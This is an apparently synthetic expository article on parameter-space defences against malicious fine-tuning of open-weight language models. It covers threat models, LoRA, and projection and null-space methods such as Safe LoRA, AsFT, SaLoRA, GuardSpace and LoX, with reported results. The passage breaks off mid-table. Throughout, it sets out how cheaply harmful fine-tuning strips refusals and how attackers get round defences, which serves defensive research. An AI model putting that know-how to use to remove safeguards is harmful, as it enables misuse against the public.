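# Parameter-Space Protections Against Malicious Fine-Tuning of Open-Weight Models

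## Why safeguards in downloadable models can be trained away

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually build in safeguards before release, for example by training the model to refuse harmful requests or trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to defeat those safeguards. Parameter-space protections are designed to stop it by acting on the parameters or on the changes that training may make to them.

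A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers, and most current models have billions of them. Most are stored in large tables called weight matrices. Text enters the model as lists of numbers called activation vectors, each layer multiplies those vectors by its matrices, and the model then assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit a vast body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the same process from the finished weights, using a new and much smaller set of examples.

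Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix $W_0$ and trained two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they added to it. A layer that used to turn the vector $x$ into $W_0x$ now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The technique works equally well for honest customisers and attackers.

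### What the user gains with the weights

A company that serves a model over the internet can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor it for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the weights are public, users can trivially switch off any filter outside the model, and nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

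So the only safeguards left are those inside the weights, and the attacker decides what training the weights get next. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress that the defender commits to one defence before release, while the attacker can inspect the result before choosing the data, the training objective and the attack budget, meaning how many steps and how much data and computing power to use. According to Casper and colleagues, there are thousands of open-weight text models that someone has fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

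### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do. Zloczower and colleagues use one typical of the field, in which the attacker holds the weights, controls all later training, and wants a model that both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. A model that has lost its coherence along with its refusals is little help to anyone planning an attack. A defence can therefore succeed either by stopping the model from becoming harmful or by ensuring that the training that makes it harmful also makes it useless.

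The threat model excludes attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, therefore assume a limited computing budget and leave attackers with larger budgets to controls on computing power. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) explains that someone with those resources could build a separate harmful model, and protecting the released one would then matter less. This restriction seems fair, but it limits the value of tamper resistance, because an attacker never has to put more effort into breaking a defence than the easiest way around it requires. One way around it may be to download a different model with similar ability and weaker protection.

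Rosati and colleagues also set out what a good defence must achieve. *Strong resistance* means that no amount of harmful training pushes the model past a harmfulness threshold the defender has chosen. *Weak resistance* means that crossing the threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can carry out. The defended model should also perform about as well as before on harmless tasks and resist training on harmful data that the defender never saw. The last condition, which they treat as optional, is that the model can still learn harmless tasks at the normal speed. Without it, ordinary users would also have reason to remove the defence. Casper and colleagues think weak resistance is the most a defence can achieve in practice, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards.

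### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows about pathogens, for instance, but the model still has that knowledge. Other safeguards target the knowledge itself, either by filtering the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase what the model has already learned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a user who gets past the refusals of an unlearned model will find no hazardous knowledge, but this is true only if the training actually erased it.

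Models also seem to have a mechanism for producing harmful answers that is distinct from both refusal and knowledge. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and pruned them by setting them to zero. These weights made up roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks (tricks that get past refusals), even when the researchers had also disabled refusal, yet they could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Fine-tuning the pruned models on a few harmful examples largely brought the harmful answers back, because pruning had disrupted the models' ability to turn their knowledge into harmful answers but left the knowledge itself intact. Safeguards that remove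 knowledge look attractive for open weights because a few examples are not enough to teach a model a subject again.

### Measuring harm and ability

Since a successful attack needs harm and ability together, experiments have to measure both. For harm, many use StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed after finding that earlier graders counted almost any answer short of a refusal as a success. A language model reads each forbidden question with its answer, and judges whether the answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing. The score is

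$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0 and so does willing gibberish. A compliant answer with ratings of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.625. Against human graders the average error was 0.077, smaller than that of the seven older or rival graders in the same comparison.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing yields about 25%. The questions cover topics close to truly sensitive material but avoid the material itself, so the test measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can help, because a model may know the separate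 facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Researchers usually measure a model's general ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, or its harder successor. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaced the easy questions, required more reasoning and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the score from guessing to roughly 10%. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tamper resistance, counts an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without that limit, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model had dropped from 59% to 18%, not far above guessing. A single exam is a narrow measure of ability, but in the TamperBench experiments, scores on four other tests, of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding, mostly fell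 when MMLU-Pro scores did.

### How little training it takes

Early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid service, GPT-3.5 Turbo on between ten and a hundred harmful examples. They gave each model 330 new harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. With ten examples, the share of answers that received the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2. With a hundred examples, Llama-2's share reached 80%. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

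The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The researchers suggested that a model may lose its safety training as it learns something else, or that the goals of being helpful and being harmless may conflict.

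Both findings have held up on newer models, although the effect of harmless fine-tuning is less consistent than it appeared in 2023. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B lost substantial safety after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though less than after harmful training. In *TamperBench*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering, but these figures come from searches for the most damaging settings. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found milder effects in models that people have published. It compared eight relatives of a small Llama model with the official safety-trained version and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points, but one of the eight is the raw model from before that safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points,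 most of which comes from a single model. A set of small Qwen models showed no average loss. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore erode refusals, but not reliably, and someone who wants to remove them has a much surer method.

### Who can act, and when

Hossain and colleagues sort defences into three groups by when they act. Before release, the developer can change how the model is trained. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the training can constrain it, as *RefusalGuard* does. After fine-tuning, whoever holds the altered model can try to repair it. Han and Takahashi's adapter does this by adding a small weight update, computed once from the safe original, to any model descended from that original.

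A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers for customers can apply safeguards before, during and after fine-tuning. A developer who publishes weights can apply them only before, because an attacker has no reason to constrain the training or repair the model afterwards. Constraints and repairs can still protect honest users from accidental damage, but only defences built into the weights before release can protect an open-weight model against malicious fine-tuning.

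### The mathematics of a weight update

The defences work on weight matrices and on changes to them, and a matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the operations involved. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix maps the activation vector $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. It stretches $(1, 1)$ to three times its length, giving $(3, 3)$, and leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. *Singular value decomposition* finds such directions for any matrix. It writes $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors, called singular values. Here those are 3 and 1. A matrix acts most strongly along the directions with the largest singular values, and keeping only the few largest values gives a simpler matrix that acts in nearly the same way.

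A *subspace* is a set of vectors that contains every sum and multiple of its members. For example, the multiples of $(1, 1)$ form a subspace, which is a line through the origin. *Projection* splits a vector into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. Projecting $(4, 2)$ onto this line splits it into $(3, 3)$, which lies on the line, and $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to it. A defender can use projection to keep only the part of a weight update that lies along chosen directions, or to remove that part.

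The *null space* of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. Consider the update

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a LoRA update of rank one. It sends $(1, 1)$ to zero, so the layer with weights $W + \Delta W$ treats $(1, 1)$ just as it did before, while its output for $(1, 0)$ changes by $(1, 2)$. If harmful prompts produced only activations along $(1, 1)$, this update could not alter the layer's response to them. A null-space constraint demands this property of every update. It requires $\Delta W X = 0$, where the columns of $X$ are activations from harmful prompts.

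Training chooses each update using a *loss*, a number that is high when the model predicts badly. For language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose the loss of a single weight $w$ is $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 1$, the loss is 4 and the gradient is $-4$, so subtracting 0.1 times the gradient moves $w$ to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. Zloczower and colleagues restate the threat model in these terms. Harmful loss is the prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, capability loss is the prediction loss on general tasks, and the attacker wants to lower harmful loss without raising capability loss. When the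 gradient of the harmful loss is close to zero, each step lowers that loss very little.

### Four approaches to defence

Defenders have tried restricting the directions in which fine-tuning may change the weights, training a model before release to resist harmful updates, reshaping its weights to slow harmful training, and keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start. Researchers disagree about whether any of these protections last. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes, as its title indicates, making models more resistant by scaling up the attacks used in the defender's own training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge during a small model's initial training, and an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore it as after filtering alone. But Zloczower and colleagues kept attacking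 models protected by six different defences, and all 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, working mostly with image models, found that changing the attacker's data, method or starting point was often enough for a protected model to relearn the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one. Some defenders promise only delay. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes its method as slowing harmful fine-tuning, not preventing it. Such a delay is less useful against an attacker who can wait it out.

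## Restricting which directions fine-tuning may change

A large weight matrix can change in millions of independent directions, and fine-tuning for a new task needs only a small fraction of them. Subspace and null-space methods assume that refusals also depend on only a small fraction. If a defender can identify the weight changes that affect refusals, fine-tuning can avoid them with very little loss of performance on the new task.

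There is some evidence for this. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-2-7B model safety training and subtracted the old weights from the new. The six strongest components of the difference in each matrix were enough to recover the trained model's safety to within one percentage point. When they fine-tuned such models on school mathematics, these components weakened relative to the rest, and the models in which they weakened most also lost the most safety. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA produces an update nearly at right angles to the main directions in which the model's own weights act. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found that the activations from harmful prompts and refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat lie mostly along a few directions.

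Researchers disagree about whether the directions that matter for safety affect only safety. If they also affect ordinary tasks, preventing fine-tuning from changing them may still protect refusals, but the model will learn less.

### Using the difference that safety training made

Many developers publish two versions of a model, a base model that has only learned to continue text and a chat model that has also had instruction and safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took the difference between the two as a guide to what alignment, meaning this later training, had changed. For each layer they computed

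$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

The user fine-tunes with ordinary LoRA, and Safe LoRA acts only when the training is over. It projects the finished update $\Delta W$ onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, using the matrix

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

and measures how similar $\hat{C}\Delta W$ is to $\Delta W$. A low similarity means that the training moved the layer in directions that alignment had not used. If the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, the projected update replaces the original one, and the remaining layers keep what they learned. For speed, Hsu and colleagues replaced $\hat{C}$ with $VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. That takes about 9 milliseconds to compute instead of 2.2 seconds. Strictly speaking it is no longer a projection, because it multiplies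 each direction by a factor that grows with how much alignment changed the weights there.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on purely harmful examples and then projected every layer. The model's average harmfulness score, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, rose from 1.06 to 4.66 with ordinary LoRA and returned to 1.06 after the projection. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 3% to 96% and then fell back to 3%, and its conversation score also returned almost exactly to its original value. This suggests that the projection removed nearly everything the training had added. That is fine when all the data is harmful, but a user with a real task wants to keep some of what the model learned.

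The threshold is meant for that case. Hsu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to summarise dialogues, with some harmful examples mixed in, and projected only about 11% of the layers. The harmfulness score fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summaries' overlap with reference summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers. They warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. A later variant, *CSULoRA* (2026), preserves the part of the update that agrees with the alignment difference and gradually shrinks the rest instead of cutting it off.

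Correcting an update after training can also damage what the model has just learned. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, therefore put the restriction into the training itself. Their picture of the problem is a "narrow safety basin", a long valley in the space of possible weights. A model can move a long way along the valley, in the direction of the alignment difference, and stay safe, but a short step sideways makes it unsafe. AsFT charges for sideways movement by adding a penalty to the loss:

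$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert (I - \hat{C})\Delta W\rVert^2.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so $(I-\hat{C})\Delta W$ is the part of the update outside the alignment directions. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes that part more heavily.

To support this picture, Yang and colleagues compared the alignment direction with the directions in which harmful fine-tuning moved Llama-2-7B. The average cosine similarity was 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

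Both figures are close to zero, as is usual in a space with so many dimensions, where almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Useful updates probably also lie outside the alignment directions, in which case the penalty restricts them too.

Results conflict on whether AsFT preserves task performance. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news, with 0% to 20% of the data harmful. They measured the harmful score, which is the share of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. It averaged 4.1% with AsFT, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, and AsFT caused no loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues found large losses when they trained several models on mathematics. Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 19.7% of the problems with AsFT, against 41.2% after unrestricted training, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 69.8% to 36.6%. Only Qwen-2.5-7B did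 better with AsFT than without it.

### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

The alignment difference reflects all the training that turns a base model into a chat model, not just safety training. Computing it also requires the base model, which some developers never publish. A defender can avoid both problems by examining the chat model's internal computations as it processes a harmful prompt.

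In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful prompts from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data, the same classifier's accuracy dropped by more than 10% at each layer. Fine-tuning had altered the internal signals that normally lead to a refusal, so the researchers tried to keep those signals unchanged.

SaLoRA records the layer inputs $X_h$ that about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals produce, and finds the main directions of the layer's outputs $WX_h$. With these directions as the columns of $U$, it builds the fixed matrix

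$$M = I - UU^\top$$

and places it after the LoRA matrices, so that they contribute $MBAx$ instead of $BAx$. Whatever training does to $B$ and $A$, the module $M$ deletes the part of their output that lies along the protected directions. The update can still respond to a harmful prompt, but only in other output directions.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and tested them on harmful requests. At the smaller of two LoRA ranks, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat was 23.7% with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with Safe LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B, which gave unsafe answers to 47.8% of the requests before fine-tuning, the figures were 82.5%, 63.0% and 31.7%. The test requests came from the same public list, AdvBench, as the prompts behind $M$, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. The module also makes learning harder. With the usual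 starting values for $B$ and $A$, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions, and it matched or beat ordinary LoRA only when those values were chosen for the task.

GuardSpace moves the protection to the input side. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and store the activations entering each layer as the columns of $X$. From these they compute the covariance matrix

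$$C = XX^\top,$$

which records how strongly harmful prompts use each input direction. The method then uses $C$ twice.

Its first use is to decide which parts of the layer to train. GuardSpace applies singular value decomposition to the product of the weights and the covariance:

$$WC = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

Decomposing the product of $W$ and $C$ ranks the components by how much they contribute when the model processes harmful prompts, whereas decomposing $W$ alone would rank them by general strength. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ afterwards recovers $W$ as a sum of these components. GuardSpace freezes the leading components and uses the 128 with the smallest singular values to initialize $B$ and $A$.

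Freezing those components does not stop the trainable matrices from reacting to harmful prompts in new ways, so $C$ has a second use. An eigenvector of $C$ is a direction that $C$ only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. An eigenvalue of zero means that the sampled prompts never use that direction. Taking these unused directions as the columns of $\hat{Q}$, GuardSpace forms the projector

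$$P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^\top$$

and sends every input through $P$ before it reaches the trainable matrices, which makes the update $BAP$. To leave the model unchanged at the start, the frozen part becomes $W' = W - BAP$. Training turns $B$ and $A$ into $B^*$ and $A^*$, and the layer then computes

$$(W' + B^*A^*P)x.$$

For any sampled harmful activation, $Px = 0$, so the layer's output is still $Wx$.

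The paper defines $P$ using eigenvalues of exactly zero. But a few hundred prompts contain thousands of text fragments, which can together use every direction in a layer at least slightly. A practical version then has to accept eigenvalues near zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the sampled prompts.

### Why it works on the sample, and what happens outside it

The guarantee depends on applying the constraint to every layer, because a layer's output could still change if earlier layers changed its input. Training does not alter the table that turns text into vectors, so the first layer receives the same input as before. Its update has no effect on that input, so its output stays the same. The second layer then receives the same input as before and also produces the same output, and this continues through the last layer. The model therefore gives the same probabilities for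 the start of its answer as it did before fine-tuning.

The guarantee fails if even one layer is unprotected, because that layer can pass altered activations to every layer after it. The guarantee also covers only text in the sample. Each token the model generates becomes part of its input, so if the sample contains prompts without the refusals that follow them, only the first token of the reply is protected.

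A layer with two inputs and one output shows both the protection and its limit. Suppose that fine-tuning produces the update $[3, 4]$ and that the only sampled harmful activation is $(1, 0)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the projector, the update changes the layer's output on the harmful input by 3. The projector turns the update into $[3, 4]P = [0, 4]$, which reduces that change to 0. A task input $(0, 1)$ keeps its full change of 4, so the model can still learn the task. A harmful prompt that was not in the sample might produce the activation $(0.8, 0.6)$. For this prompt, the projector reduces the change in output from $3 \times 0.8 + 4 \times 0.6 = 4.8$ to $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, but the calculation doesn't show whether 2.4 is small enough to preserve the refusal.

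That depends on how well the sample covers harmful prompts in general, which only experiments can show. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 prompts, the harmful score on prompts outside the sample was 24.8%. With more than about 220 prompts, it settled at 4% to 6%. Prompts from three different public collections gave similar results, which is encouraging, although such collections contain mostly blunt requests.

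### GuardSpace's results

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them unsafe, and then tested it on new malicious prompts and new mathematics problems. The model had a harmful score of 3.6% after fine-tuning with GuardSpace, compared with 14.4% with AsFT and 56.0% with ordinary LoRA. It solved 28.0% of the mathematics problems with GuardSpace, 26.0% with AsFT and 23.8% with LoRA. Before fine-tuning, it had a harmful score of 2.4% and solved 13.8% of the problems.

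The researchers repeated the experiment with different shares of unsafe data. The harmful scores, in per cent, were:

| Unsafe share of the data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

The dip for ordinary LoRA at 15% suggests a lot of noise, so differences of a point or two mean little. GuardSpace's lead at the higher shares is far larger, but its accuracy advantage is less certain. AsFT solved slightly more problems at 15% and 20%, and the two methods had the same average accuracy across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. On Gemma-2-9B, GuardSpace solved 70.2% of problems, compared with 74.2% for AsFT and 77.2% for the model before any fine-tuning.

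Nearly all the protection comes from $P$. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and kept the special starting values, the harmful score rose from 3.6% to 52.0%. When they kept $P$ and used ordinary starting values, the score rose only to 5.2%. Rankings in this field evidently depend a lot on who runs the test. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA, it did worse than every method they reported, and they left it out of the comparison.

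### Adding activations and changing coordinates

Two papers from 2026 argue that restricting weight updates in this way is not enough, for different reasons. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from the two things that determine a layer's output, its weights $W$ and its input $h$. If fine-tuning changes both by small amounts, the output before the layer's nonlinear step changes by approximately

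$$W\Delta h + \Delta W h.$$

Restricting the weights controls the second term, but the first can still grow if earlier layers produce a different input. Restricting only the activations on known prompts still lets fine-tuning change the weights in ways that alter the response to other prompts.

An exact null-space constraint on every layer would make $\Delta h$ zero on the sampled prompts, so the first objection would not apply to them. But Peng and colleagues constrain only the output matrix of the feed-forward part of each block, so the inputs to that matrix can shift. Their method projects the matrix's updates onto directions with eigenvalues below a small threshold, much as GuardSpace does. It also penalizes changes in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder to decide which ones matter. This separate network describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from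 a large set. During fine-tuning, the penalty keeps the features linked to refusal close to their original values on harmful prompts.

On three ordinary tasks, the combined method gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an average harmful score of 10.8%, against 18.9% for AsFT and 52.5% for standard fine-tuning, and it matched standard fine-tuning in accuracy. Each half of the method helped by itself, but the two together did best on all four models tested. In a film-review task, the harmful score rose from 10.5% to 30.8% as the share of harmful examples in the data rose from 5% to 50%. Larger training steps raised the score from 35% to 68%, while AsFT's rose from 47% to 82%. Peng and colleagues also note that a good sparse autoencoder is expensive to train and that they tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on explicit harmful requests.

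Kim and colleagues think the problem comes from how defenders describe the weights. A matrix normally has one number for each pair of input and output coordinates, and safety-relevant information may be spread over very many of those numbers. Freezing some of them leaves the rest open to change. In one test on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the numbers lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks and direct harmful requests from 53.8% to 34.0%, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4%.

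Their method, WSR-Tune, first rotates the coordinates. It takes the directions $U$ from the activations of harmful prompts and refusals and rewrites each matrix as

$$\widetilde{W} = WU.$$

This does not change what the layer computes, provided that the input is rotated to match. It does change what each number stands for. A column of $\widetilde{W}$ now describes the response to one main direction of harmful-prompt activity, so fewer numbers should carry most of the safety behaviour. WSR-Tune measures how sensitive the refusal loss is to each number, freezes the most sensitive ones and trains the others. Freezing 10% in these coordinates brought the attack success rate down to 14.7%, lower than freezing half the numbers in the old ones. (Spectral reparameterization, despite the similar name, alters the released weights to slow later training.)

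Across six chat models, WSR-Tune had the best combined change in safety and task accuracy of the nine protective methods compared. This measure adds the percentage-point changes in the two, and other methods often had lower attack success rates. The gain from the rotation was sometimes modest. For Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after unrestricted fine-tuning, 9.2% when the researchers froze sensitive numbers in the original coordinates, and 6.9% when they froze them in the rotated ones. Using the rotated coordinates instead of the original ones lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The models were fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, so the results concern accidental damage more than deliberate attack.

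### The constraint stays with whoever trains

GuardSpace's $P$, SaLoRA's $M$ and AsFT's penalty are parts of a training procedure. Nothing in the published weights enforces them, so a downloader can train without them. Safe LoRA depends even more on the user's cooperation, because the user has to finish fine-tuning and then choose to undo part of it.

The low harmful scores in the table above come from models whose trainer used the defence while fine-tuning on partly harmful data, so they do not measure the tamper resistance of a released model. GuardSpace's test without $P$, which gave a harmful score of 52.0%, is closer to what a downloader would get by omitting the projector.

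The results are relevant to fine-tuning services, whose customers may supply data containing harmful examples, because the tests with mixed data closely resemble this situation. A service would also want to know how well the methods work against customers who study the defence and design their data to evade it. The methods add little work for careful users who train a downloaded model themselves. On one graphics processor, SaLoRA needed about seven minutes of preparation for a three-hour training run.

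### Strengthening alignment before release

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, uses the same kind of geometry but acts on the weights before publication. It needs no cooperation from the person who trains the model next, which makes it a release-time defence. Perin and colleagues take the difference $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ that safety training made to each matrix, find its $k$ strongest components and add more of them:

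$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Proj}_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}}).$$

In the main experiment, $k$ was 6 and $\alpha$ was 1.25, so the six strongest components were scaled to 2.25 times their original size. The calculation requires no further training. It is meant to move the model away from the edge of the region where it behaves safely, so that the same change from fine-tuning no longer moves it outside that region.

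The researchers tested LoX on a Llama-2-7B model that they had safety-trained with 65,600 examples. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, attacks succeeded 7% of the time with LoX and 52% without it. After fine-tuning on a small set of purely harmful examples, the rates were 9% with LoX and 63% without it. An attack that trains the model to adopt a different identity still succeeded 42.3% of the time with LoX, compared with 84.3% without it. The model remained easy to adapt to honest uses, solving 36.5% of the GSM8K problems after fine-tuning, compared with 37.1% without LoX.

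The protection was less reliable when conditions changed. On a version of the model with about a third as much safety training, LoX raised the identity attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On a Mistral model, it lowered that attack's success rate from 36.6% to 3.3% but barely helped after Alpaca training, lowering the rate from 69% to 66%. Longer training on Dolly raised attack success to 33% in the most helpful LoX model, compared with 60% in its unprotected counterpart. With the largest training steps tried on GSM8K, LoX gave no consistent benefit. Developers cannot simply increase $\alpha$ to compensate, because too much extrapolation makes the model produce nonsense.

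These experiments used fixed attacks that were not adapted to LoX. Perin and colleagues also observe that applying LoX requires having an unaligned version of the model. If the developer also publishes that base version, a malicious user has little reason to attack the strengthened model.

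## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Projection methods assume that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in the weights and that those directions have little effect on other behaviour. Good evidence supports the first assumption, including the LoX results. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients of different refusal examples lie in one low-dimensional subspace, so a single general example gives almost the same correction as a whole batch.

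*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the second assumption and found no support for it. The paper looked in both weights and activations for a safety subspace, a set of directions that carries safe behaviour and nothing else. It names Safe LoRA and SaLoRA among the methods that need such a subspace.

### How the test works

The researchers used Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They built candidate subspaces from two kinds of weight difference:

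$$\Delta_A = W_A - W_0, \qquad \Delta_S = W_S - W_0.$$

Here $W_0$ is the base model and $W_A$ is the developer's aligned version. Because $\Delta_A$ reflects more than safety training, the researchers also trained a version, $W_S$, on only the safe answers in BeaverTails, a public collection of questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

Singular value decomposition of either difference gives its strongest output directions. With the top $k$ of these as the columns of $U_k$, the two projections are

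$$P_k = U_kU_k^\top, \qquad P_k^\perp = I - P_k.$$

The researchers then fine-tuned the aligned or safety-tuned model, producing a task update $\Delta_T$. They added back either $P_k\Delta_T$, the part parallel to the candidate subspace, or $P_k^\perp\Delta_T$, the part orthogonal to it. They varied $k$ from 1% to 99% of the available directions.

Any projection makes an update smaller, and a smaller update does less harm whatever its direction. Two controls deal with this. One uses randomly chosen singular vectors of the same weight difference instead of the strongest ones, and the other takes its directions from a random matrix. A further measure, the energy-kept ratio, gives the share of an update that survives the projection:

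$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta_T\rVert_F^2}.$$

### Useful and harmful training in the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on unsafe answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 and averaged the ratings.

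The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with $k$ for both kinds of update and all three choices of directions, so harmful training neither favoured nor avoided the alignment directions. The choice of directions mattered more for how the surviving part of the update changed the model's behaviour. The table compares the strongest quarter of the directions in the alignment difference with a quarter taken from a random matrix. The arrows show the change from the aligned model to the fully fine-tuned one.

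| Model | Accuracy, full update (%) | Strongest quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, full update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
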